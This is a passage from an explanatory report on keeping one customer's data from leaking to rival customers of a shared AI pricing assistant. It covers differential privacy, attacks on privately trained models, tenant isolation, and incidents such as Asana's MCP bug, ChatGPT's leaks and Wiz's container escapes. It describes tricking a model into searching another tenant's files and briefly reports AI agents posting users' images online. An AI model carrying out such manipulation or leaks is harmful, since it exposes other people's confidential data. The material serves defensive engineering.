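A program called a privacy accountant calculates the ε for the whole run from the sampling probability, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chosen δ. Developers usually choose ε first and use the accountant to find how much noise they need.

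Bigger batches dilute the noise, because the software adds the same amount to a batch of a thousand documents as to a batch of a million. They also require more computing, as does calculating separate gradients, since ordinary training needs only their sum.

The guarantee assumes that an attacker can see the weights after every step, so a vendor can release several checkpoints from one run without weakening the guarantee. The same limit applies to a rival who combines those checkpoints, as More and colleagues did with Pythia. But if the vendor retrains from scratch every month on the same documents, the simple accounting adds the ε values, and twelve runs at ε = 2 give a total of ε = 24.

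### Documents, users and firms

An epsilon means little until the developer says whose data it covers. Suppose that the vendor guarantees ε = 2 for each document and A contributes ten documents. The simple calculation then gives only ε = 20 for A as a whole, which allows its data to change the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million. The other number gets worse too. For *k* documents, δ grows to

δ × (*e*^(*k*ε) − 1) / (*e*^ε − 1),

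so a δ of one in ten billion for one document becomes about 0.8% for ten. In the earlier example, A contributed 500 documents, and by this calculation it would have no protection at all.

That calculation works for any private procedure, so it sometimes greatly overestimates DP-SGD's privacy loss. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, derived the exact worst-case guarantee for a user with several documents. In their examples, ε grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents, whereas under the general method, with δ held fixed, it grew exponentially. Their result lets a developer promise the same protection with much less noise, but protecting a user with several documents still takes more noise than protecting a user with one.

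A per-document guarantee also protects users unequally. In the Enron email collection that Chua and colleagues used, half the senders had written two emails or fewer, and one had written 5,049. The same epsilon per email protects that half fairly well but hardly protects the sender of 5,049 emails.

User-level training gives everyone the same guarantee. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways to do it. The developer can limit how many documents each user contributes, then run DP-SGD with enough extra noise to hide that many documents. Alternatively, the developer can sample random users instead of random documents, combine each user's gradients into one, and clip the result. Both methods require choosing the document limit carefully, because a high limit may require more noise and a low one discards data. In the first method, setting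 the limit to the median number of documents per user worked well.

Differential privacy can make a model much less accurate. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails and measured its perplexity on unseen ones. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. With the second method, perplexity was 18.6 without noise. With a privacy guarantee for each sender, perplexity rose to 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1.

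Charles and colleagues used much more data. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on articles from 8,759 news sites, treating each site as one user. Private fine-tuning beat no fine-tuning on both datasets. The news sites are the closest match to our hotels, because each is an organisation with many documents. However, the main privacy calculations for them assumed ten times as many sites as the dataset contained. A vendor with 200 hotels has only about a fortieth of the real number, so the news result is weak evidence that private fine-tuning would work for it.

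For the hotels, each owner has to count as one user, as with contributor counts. If the software counts one company's five hotels as five users, the company's guarantee is about five times weaker. The vendor also has to keep track of each document's owner throughout the training system. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, none of the well-known libraries for private training yet supported the method that samples whole users.

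### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. With one billion weights, it was then the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

Google split long documents into several sequences and combined short ones into single sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. A short document that appeared seven times would have ε = 14 by the simple calculation.

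In *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The model might therefore be able to provide a rate that hotel A printed on 50 invoices. Sinha and McKenna add that a guarantee for each user would be better where the developer can tell whose data is whose.

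The model is much weaker than Google's ordinary model of the same size.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training produced a model about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2. But it would be expected to cause the large loss on trivia, because it suppresses rare facts whether or not they are secret, and many trivia answers appear in only a few places.

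Google also ran the usual 50-token memorization test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma completed none of them, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model completed some. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but the test measures long copies and would not detect a three-digit room rate. For short secrets, the evidence is the mathematical proof of the guarantee, which applies to each sequence separately.

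### Private fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Most vendors would use DP-SGD only to fine-tune an existing model, which leaves that model's original training data unprotected. If hotel A's manager once pasted the rate plan into a consumer chatbot and the provider trained a model on it, a pricing vendor that later fine-tunes that model with DP-SGD would not remove the plan from it.

The tools for private fine-tuning have improved. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes Google's open-source library, which includes components for clipping, noise, sampling, accounting and auditing. The library's developers used it for VaultGemma. In June 2026, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk on how businesses can use the library to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete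 using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a tool that suggests code to programmers, whose employers may share hotel A's worry about rivals.

The loss of quality remains the main obstacle. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it with a second system that learns during training how much to clip and how much noise to add. In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) describes the gap between earlier private methods and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, even when developers train only a small set of extra weights. Wu reports a better balance of privacy and quality from selective fine-tuning.

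Part of this loss consists of false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 355 articles on AI and science that did not exist when GPT-J's original training data was collected. They then gave the model the titles of those articles, had it write its own versions, and used software to check each claim against the real article.

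| | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning taught the model nothing measurable about the AI topics. The differences in the table are small and the checking software makes mistakes, but human annotators found a wider gap. In the more accurate AI articles, the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% at ε = 16.

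Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private model often had better perplexity on a topic than the ordinary one but wrote fewer true claims about it. A vendor that checked only perplexity might therefore miss the problem and release an assistant that invents corporate rates. B may act on an invented rate, even though it doesn't expose A's real one.

The private models learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and under the stricter privacy budgets they failed to learn even the most frequent facts in the test. This is partly what the vendor of a pricing assistant wants, because the model is much more likely to learn booking rules that appear in every hotel's documents than a rate that appears only in A's.

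### What attacks recover from privately trained models

After Carlini and colleagues had tested DP-SGD on a small model, other researchers attacked larger ones that had started from public weights.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, with and without a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8 per record. They generated about four million tokens from each model and counted how many personal details from the training data appeared in the output. The largest model they tested this way leaked 23% of the details in the court cases without differential privacy and 3% with it. Details that occurred only once in the training data leaked from the unprotected models but not from those trained with differential privacy.

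Another of their tests is closer to hotel B's position. The attacker had the text around a missing detail and a list of 100 candidates for it, one of them correct.

| Training data | Correct guesses, ordinary training | Correct guesses, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 70% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 51% | 4% |
| Healthcare reviews | 28% | 4% |

Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, and the researchers had excluded details that the public model could already predict. Private training therefore removed most, but not all, of the leak. B could succeed more often, because it may be able to narrow A's rate to ten candidates instead of a hundred.

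Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tested a range of privacy budgets. They planted about 90 copies of a secret code in the training data, making up 0.25% of the samples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could reproduce the code, including when the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, a common type of small add-on to a model's weights. With DP-SGD, the code's exposure fell sharply even at ε = 50.

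The formal guarantee doesn't explain that result. At ε = 50 per sample, multiplying by 90 for the 90 copies gives ε = 4,500, which is too large to rule out memorization. Clipping and noise evidently disrupted memorization far more than the worst-case bound guarantees.

Du and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack and scored it by how often it ranked a training text above a text from outside the training data. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The score fell from as high as 97.8% without differential privacy to about 58% with it, and reducing ε further made little difference.

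### Whether a large epsilon is worth having

Companies often choose epsilons of 7 or more, at which the worst-case guarantee promises almost no protection, yet the attacks above mostly failed at such values. Lowy and colleagues suggest this is because the definition protects against someone who knows every record except one, while a realistic attacker knows only what kind of population the data came from. They model an attacker who has a list of records twice the size of the dataset and knows that the dataset is a random half of that list.

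This uncertainty can make a large epsilon protect as well as a small one. In one example, a procedure with ε = 7.5 limited such an attacker to a 52.5% success rate, the maximum that ε = 0.1 would guarantee. But that procedure chooses one option from a short list, which is much simpler than training a language model, and the result holds only for some populations. Protection was weaker when the records differed more from each other, because an unusual record is easier to detect.

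The argument is also weakest for markets like our hotels'. Lowy and colleagues show that their realistic attacker and the worst-case attacker are the same when the dataset holds a single record, since there are no other records to be uncertain about. B knows its own data and which hotels compete downtown, and some of those hotels may help it. With five contributors, B is much closer to the worst-case attacker than a stranger attacking a dataset of 100,000 news articles.

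Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than a proof, because a better attack may succeed. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that used the model's weights and concluded that the benefits of a large epsilon "cannot be taken for granted". *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that identified 83% of the training texts of an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 model, with a 1% false alarm rate. The paper warns that tests with weaker attacks may have substantially understated the risk. Its main result does not involve private training, so it doesn't overturn the finding of Du and colleagues, but their 58% comes from one attack, and a better one might score higher.

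A vendor that can't train at ε = 1 should probably still use DP-SGD at ε = 8 instead of ordinary fine-tuning, since the measured reduction in leakage is large. But it shouldn't tell hotel A that the mathematics guarantees this reduction.

### Votes, private answers and artificial data

A vendor can also train models without noisy gradients and add the noise later. In Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), the vendor splits the data into separate parts, trains an ordinary model called a teacher on each, and adds noise to the count of the teachers' votes, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

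Suppose the vendor divides its 200 hotels into 20 groups of ten, keeping each owner's hotels together, and trains one teacher per group. The teachers vote on whether downtown hotels will sell out on Friday. A's data can change only one vote, however many documents A contributed, so the guarantee covers the whole firm rather than a single document. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to each count gives ε = 1. The noise reverses a 17 to 3 vote about once in 500 times and an 11 to 9 vote 28% of the time. PATE therefore works well when the groups agree, which is also when the answer depends least on any one hotel.

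Every vote uses up more of the budget, and repeated votes on one question are especially revealing. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* notes, in its discussion of PATE, that more noise can make an attack easier. With very little noise, a vote of 17 to 3 always returns "yes", and B learns only which side won. With more noise, "no" sometimes wins, and B can estimate the count from how often that happens. The vendor can prevent this by storing each answer and reusing it whenever the question is repeated. It can also have the teachers answer a fixed set of public questions, train a final model on those answers, and give customers access only to that model.

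Private prediction adds protection to a model's answers without changing its weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this suits commercial services better than DP-SGD, which defends against someone who holds the weights, because customers see only the outputs. B is in that position, with no access to the vendor's servers. However, a language model writes one token at a time, and each token can reveal something. If each token used ε = 0.01, a 300-token answer would use ε = 3 under simple accounting, and B could then ask another question. The paper's method adjusts its noise to how much several models disagree, and it uses a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which depends on assumptions about where the data came from.

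Private synthetic data moves the protection to an earlier stage. The vendor fine-tunes a model on the hotels' documents with DP-SGD, uses it to generate artificial bookings and emails, and trains the pricing assistant on those. The vendor can reuse the artificial documents without using more of the privacy budget, and staff can read them before anyone else does. But the generator has the same weaknesses as any privately fine-tuned model. If it makes false statements about Wikipedia topics, it will probably get bookings wrong too, and the assistant will learn those errors.

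AI companies can use differential privacy when summarizing what people do with their models, whereas Anthropic's Clio relies on minimum counts and instructions. Google Research published two articles on private summaries in late 2025, "Toward provably private insights into AI use" in October and "A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use" in December. Such a system can let each user add to only a few topic counts, add noise to the counts, and release only topics whose noisy count passes a threshold. If the model writing the summary sees only the released topics, it can't repeat a striking detail from a conversation, though the summary will be vaguer than one written from the conversations themselves. Fake accounts don't help an attacker much, because the noise hides whether the target added to the count.

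### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole market, and isn't meant to. Suppose the hotels' data shows that downtown hotels cut corporate rates by 15% in November. A private model can learn this pattern because it would appear even without A's data. If B assumes that A follows the pattern, B may guess A's plan correctly, but the definition doesn't count this as a leak. For the same reason, noise can't prevent the harm alleged in the Agri Stats case, that processors used industry averages to find prices they could safely raise.

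Other contributors may also hold A's secret. A's largest corporate client might upload its copy of the contract to the same assistant, and a travel agency might upload another. Removing everything A contributed would then leave the rate in the dataset, so even a perfect guarantee for A would not protect the rate. Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between protecting the people who supplied a text and protecting the people it is about. The vendor could treat A, the client and the agency as one unit, but it would have to know who shares which secrets and add more noise for the larger unit.

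The guarantee also depends on the code matching the mathematics. Many developers shuffle the documents and work through them in order, because this is faster than drawing a fresh random batch at every step, but calculate ε as if they had drawn random batches. Charles and colleagues did this in their own experiments. They warn that shuffling can give less privacy than the calculated ε indicates, and that nobody should report guarantees for real private data this way. Google also loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches at first, then switched to random sampling and padded or trimmed the batches to keep them the same size. A customer that sees only the reported ε can't tell which method the vendor used.

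Finally, private training protects only the data used for training. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a test with GPT-2 models fine-tuned at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The researchers fed each model 1,500 new texts and recorded its hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing its input. At every ε, they could match all of the hidden states to the right texts. B would not normally see those numbers, but private training also doesn't protect the text the assistant receives in an ordinary conversation. If a faulty search copies A's contract into B's context, the assistant can read the rate from the contract, even if the vendor trained the model privately.

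## Keeping each customer's data and model changes apart

The vendor therefore also has to use tenant isolation to keep hotel A's contract out of hotel B's context. This is mostly ordinary software engineering that long predates language models. Where isolation works, B learns nothing from A's data, whereas differential privacy only limits what B learns. But because customers of a pricing assistant share a lot, isolation has to work in many places.

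### Following one request

Suppose a manager at hotel B asks the assistant what rate to offer a company that wants 40 rooms on a Tuesday in November. Hotel A's data could enter the process at eight points, some before the model writes its answer and some after.

| Step | How A's data could enter | What keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The software mistakes B's manager for one of A's | The server sets the tenant from a verified login |
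| Application cache | A reply meant for A arrives on B's connection | The server checks who owns each item it gets back |
| History and memory | Notes from A's sessions load into B's | Every note has a tenant label, and every lookup uses it |
| Document search | A's contract is the best match | The search covers only B's documents |
| Tools | A booking tool with access to every hotel fetches A's figures | The tool can open only B's records |
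| Model weights | The model memorized A's rate in training | The vendor trains no shared weights on customers' data |
| Model server | The server applies A's adapter or reuses A's stored results | The server selects adapters and caches by tenant |
| Delivery and logs | B receives A's answer, or someone later copies A's log | The server checks the recipient, and the vendor restricts and deletes logs |

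If each of the eight steps had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Some of these steps fail much more often than others, but a failure in any one of them is enough to expose A's rate.

### Code or instructions

The vendor's software can either fetch only B's documents, which keeps A's contract out of the context, or load every hotel's documents and instruct the model to use only the current customer's information. The second approach leaves A's rate in the model's input and relies on the model not to use it. Tests by Fairoze and colleagues showed that models can leak a number despite such an instruction. The instruction can also fail without an attack, if the model doesn't identify whose contract it is quoting.

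An AI assistant can leak one customer's files to another if the model chooses which tenant's files to search. Assistants often write their own search requests, which may specify both the search words and the customer whose files to search. Suppose hotels A and B share an assistant whose model fills in both. If B's manager claims to manage hotel A as well, the model may put A's name in the request, and the database will return A's files because the request looks valid. The software should instead take the tenant from the user's login, which nothing typed in the chat can change, and let the model choose only the search words.

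Tools also need separate access for each customer. If the booking tool has a master password for all 200 hotels, hotel B could get hotel A's bookings by tricking the model. A temporary pass that opens only B's records prevents this, even if B has completely tricked the model.

### Document stores and embeddings

Retrieval systems usually search by meaning. The software splits each document into passages, and a small model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way. The database then scores each passage, often by the cosine of the angle between the two lists *u* and *v*,

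similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

and returns the passages with the highest scores.

The tenant filter has to run before the database picks the best-matching passages. Suppose 200 hotels keep similar documents in one collection. When hotel B searches, the software finds the ten best matches across the whole collection, then discards the ones that aren't B's. Each match has about a 1 in 200 chance of being B's, so about 95% of the time B gets nothing.

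Filtering after the search can also leak information. B could upload a note that mentions a company, then search for that company. If B's own note doesn't come back, at least ten passages from other hotels must have matched better, which suggests that some of them do business with the company. The discarded passages also pass through the application's memory, and perhaps its error logs, where another fault could expose them.

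Even with an early filter, a shared index may reveal something about one hotel's data to another. Many systems also match keywords and give rare words more weight, commonly log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. If a client's name appears in 10 of a million passages, its weight is 11.5 using natural logarithms. If A then uploads 90 more passages that name the client, the weight falls to 9.2, and the order of B's search results may change. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit such shared word counts.

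A separate index for each hotel avoids these problems. The embeddings take up little extra space, since the vendor stores every hotel's passages anyway, but the vendor now has 200 indexes to update, back up and monitor. The vendor also has to copy shared material, such as the city's events calendar, into every index or keep it in another one that all the hotels can search. This is manageable for 200 hotels, but a consumer service with a billion users will more likely rely on labels and filters.

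A short text can often be recovered from its embedding, so a vendor shouldn't treat embeddings as anonymous. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts with a guess at the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and a passage of that length could easily contain A's client and rate. The attacker needs the embedding and access to the model that made it. B would normally see no embeddings, but the vendor should still guard them as carefully as the documents, and delete them when it deletes the documents.

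On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that lets AI assistants read and change customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, a bug could have shown one organisation's information to MCP users at another. The bug seems to have been there from the start, so it may have lasted 34 days before Asana found it on 4 June and took the server offline.

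Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposed information could include task details, comments and uploaded files, though the user's own permissions limited what the server could return. Asana found no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but it asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

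Asana did not notify the customers who might be affected until 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the status messages, which described the outage as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. If hotel A's plans had been exposed, it would have had no reason to change them during those 12 days.

### Histories, memories and connections

A chat service has to store each conversation under the right user and return it to that user. In March 2023, ChatGPT failed at the second step. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. Each connection worked as two queues, and a server put a request into one and took the next reply from the other.

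If someone cancelled a request after it had entered the first queue, the reply could stay behind in the second queue. The next request on that connection then received that reply, even if a different user had sent the request. The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server treated it as a valid answer.

The fault was rare until 1 a.m. on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of other users' chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed the number of subscribers whose details reached someone else was extremely low.

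A tenant label on the stored data would not have prevented this, because the mix-up happened after the lookup. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that whatever Redis returns belongs to the user who asked. Similar faults are possible wherever customers share a component that holds data between requests. cside's *AI API security* (2026) lists caches, connection pools, load balancers, routers, gateways and queues among these components, and argues that fast-growing providers keep adding them to meet demand. cside sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the 2023 incident fits its description well.

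Checks on the server can't help if an attacker acts through the victim's own login. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's website, which researchers at Parameter Labs reported in October 2026. The attacker published a chat containing a specially prepared chart and sent the victim the link. When the victim opened it, a maths component on the page ran the attacker's code, which could copy all the victim's private chats to another server. On ChatGPT's server, this looked like the victim reading their own conversations. The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts. OpenAI rated the flaw critical, paid them $5,000, and fixed it on 26 October, eight days after their report.

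Users also publish conversations themselves, sometimes without realising who can find them. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reported that at least 200 shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results in July 2026, some with CVs and health details. Anthropic replied that the users had made those chats public (Mukherjee, 2026, *Claude's "Private" Chats Turned Up on Google*). Tenant isolation had not failed, but hotel B could still have searched Google for A's name.

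An assistant's saved memories can also leak data, because they outlast the conversation and may belong to a person who works for several firms. Suppose a consultant sets prices for both hotels through one login. If the assistant saves A's November plan as a note about the consultant, it may load that note when the consultant turns to B's prices. This can happen even when the software works as designed, because the note does belong to the consultant. To prevent the leak, the vendor has to file each note under both the person and the client, and load it only when both match.

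### Separate adapters

The vendor can keep A's data out of the weights by not training on customers' documents at all. If it wants the assistant to learn each hotel's style and booking rules, it can train a separate adapter for each hotel. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the shared base model's weights stay fixed. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, a request from hotel A uses

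*W* + *UV*,

where *U* and *V* are two much smaller tables trained on A's documents. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *U* has 16 columns and *V* has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% as many.

Adapters are small enough for the vendor to keep a separate one for each hotel. If the vendor adapts 200 such tables and stores each weight in two bytes, one hotel's adapter takes about 52 megabytes, and adapters for 200 hotels take about 10 gigabytes. By comparison, 200 separate copies of a model with eight billion weights would take 3,200 gigabytes. The vendor also needs to load the base model only once. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one shared model.

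If customer A's documents affect only A's adapter, and the server uses that adapter only for A's requests, nothing the adapter memorized can reach customer B through the weights. In differential privacy terms, epsilon is zero for this route, and the vendor doesn't need to add noise.

An adapter trained on all the hotels' documents together gives the vendor none of this protection. The base model hasn't changed, but every hotel's requests pass through adapter weights that depend on A's data. Such an adapter has about 26 million weights, more than enough to store a few hundred corporate rates. LoRA adapters also memorized the codes that Du and colleagues planted.

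Separate adapters can also fail in more ordinary ways. The server may load the wrong one after a restart. The vendor may later average the hotels' adapters to improve the base model, or use A's adapted model to write training examples for everyone. An engineer might paste a good answer from A's session into the instructions for every hotel's assistant, which would spread A's information without any training.

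### Lost learning

Separating customers' data makes forecasts much less accurate, because most of what improves them is shared across customers. Suppose the vendor wants to estimate how much a convention raises demand, and one hotel's records give an estimate with a typical error of 14 percentage points. Pooling the records of 200 hotels that respond in the same way and have independent errors would cut the error by a factor of √200, to about one point. Real hotels differ and have busy weeks at the same time, so the gain would be smaller, but a single hotel may have seen only three conventions.

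New customers lose the most when customers' data isn't pooled, which is why the RealPage settlement makes an exception for some new buildings. The Willow Bridge settlement bans pooling and does nothing to reduce this loss.

The vendor can recover some of the loss by training the shared model on public information, such as posted prices and event calendars, and adding a private adapter for each hotel. It could also train a shared layer on pooled data with differential privacy, though 200 hotels are probably too few for that to work well. Federated learning, in which each hotel trains on its own computers and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model, does not replace separate adapters, because the shared model can still memorize what a hotel's documents contain.

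### Separate machines

Hotels with separate adapters and document stores may still share computers, and an attacker who takes control of a computer can bypass the software that separates the hotels' data. The risk is greatest at hosting companies that run models their customers upload, because some model files can contain program code.

In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz used a specially made model file to get into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing and running models. The file was in the pickle format, which can run code when a program opens it. Wiz reported that a malicious model could have gained higher privileges on the shared machines and reached other customers' models. It also found that a malicious application could have taken over the system Hugging Face used to build and deploy software.

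Wiz then found a similar weakness at Replicate, another hosting company. Replicate ran each customer's model in a container, which separates programs that share one computer. According to Cyber Security News, the researchers gained full control inside their own container. That container shared its network connections with another container, which was connected to a Redis server. The traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could find the connection and try to change a queue that served several customers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* says the vulnerabilities it found across such providers could have exposed millions of private models and applications.

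Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it. There was no evidence that anyone had used it to reach customers' data, according to a report carried by Vulners. Wiz also published similar findings about SAP AI Core, a business platform. According to TechTarget, Wiz's researchers uploaded malicious models, escaped from their containers and moved through the services. Hotel B would have to commit a crime to try this, and most hotels wouldn't know how. The danger to Hotel A comes mainly from professional attackers, who could sell what they find.

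Large cloud companies separate more of the work. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Google's Vertex AI tunes a model in a project dedicated to the customer's project, runs custom jobs in a second, and deploys the finished model in a third. Unit 42 also found a flaw that let a custom job gain extra privileges. Even without such flaws, if the pricing vendor tunes all 200 hotels' models from one project, Google's boundaries isolate the hotels only as a group, so the vendor has to separate them from one another.

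Giving each of the 200 hotels its own machine would cost about $3.5 million a year if a suitable processor costs $2 an hour. Four shared processors would cost about $70,000 and might be enough, because most hotels ask few questions at any moment. Sharing also lets the server answer several requests together, which uses the processor much more efficiently. A sensible compromise is to share the machines that run only the vendor's own model and use separate ones for anything that runs customers' code.

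### Hardware-protected computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data even from someone who controls the machine. The processor encrypts an area of memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so other customers' programs and the hosting company's administrators can read only scrambled data.

The chip also lets a customer check what software is running, a process called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A's computer checks the fingerprint against that of a version it trusts and sends its contract only if they match. Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

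This would have made an attack like the one on Hugging Face much less useful, because an attacker who took over the machine couldn't simply have read A's model from memory. It would have helped less at Replicate, where the queue was outside the customers' containers, unless the customers had also encrypted the messages in the queue.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that confidential computing slowed language models on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7% for most typical requests and almost not at all for the largest models.

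The hardware doesn't protect against mistakes in the approved software. If the vendor's search code omits the tenant filter, the chip will still certify that the approved code is running, and B will receive A's contract over an encrypted connection. The hardware also doesn't separate two hotels whose data is in the same protected area. Giving each hotel its own area solves that, but the server then can't answer their requests together, and the vendor loses much of the saving from shared machines. Response times may still reveal something about other users' requests.

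Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent protected processors from Intel and AMD. They built a device for less than $1,000, placed it between the processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys, including ones used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected. Hotel B can't enter the data centre, but a dishonest employee of the hosting company might, and this technology is supposed to guard against such employees.

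### What the providers promise

The main AI companies exempt business customers' data from training by default, but not consumers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. Google Cloud's service terms also bar it from training on customers' data without their permission or instruction.

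The distinction between consumer and commercial accounts also applies to research. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 coding sessions for the evaluation organisation METR. All came from Free, Pro and Max plans, and none from Team, Enterprise or API customers. If A's manager worked on the rate plan in a personal Pro account, that conversation could have been in the sample.

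Data that a company collects for training can also leak before any model memorizes it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said the links to the images were not publicly accessible and most of the images had since been removed. It was unclear whether the figure meant 53 images or 53 users, though Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports more than 50 images. Opting out of training would apparently have kept a user's images out of this incident.

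Some of the newest models come with weaker promises about data retention. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as it stood in late November 2026, requires data to be kept for at least 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Anthropic says it needs this because it can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests across sessions and accounts. Eligible customers can still get zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time.

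Anthropic plans to replace that exception with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in fall 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the records. The service is free, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. OpenAI is testing a different system, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That system is meant to detect misuse across related interactions while keeping zero retention, by sending OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

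Under terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

Shorter retention protects A from a later theft or a careless employee because the vendor stores less of A's data. It doesn't prevent leaks during a request, such as when ChatGPT's faulty connections exposed users' data in 2023. It also doesn't stop a missing search filter from exposing documents that the vendor keeps on purpose.

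These promises are also made to whoever holds the account, here the pricing vendor. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the vendor could store the records in its own cloud account with its own keys, and A's and B's conversations might be stored in the same folder. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude pass zero retention on to their own business customers, but the vendor still has to separate those customers from each other. Hotel A therefore needs the vendor itself to commit to treating each hotel owner as a separate tenant in training, adapters, document search and logs.

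## Leaks through shared caches

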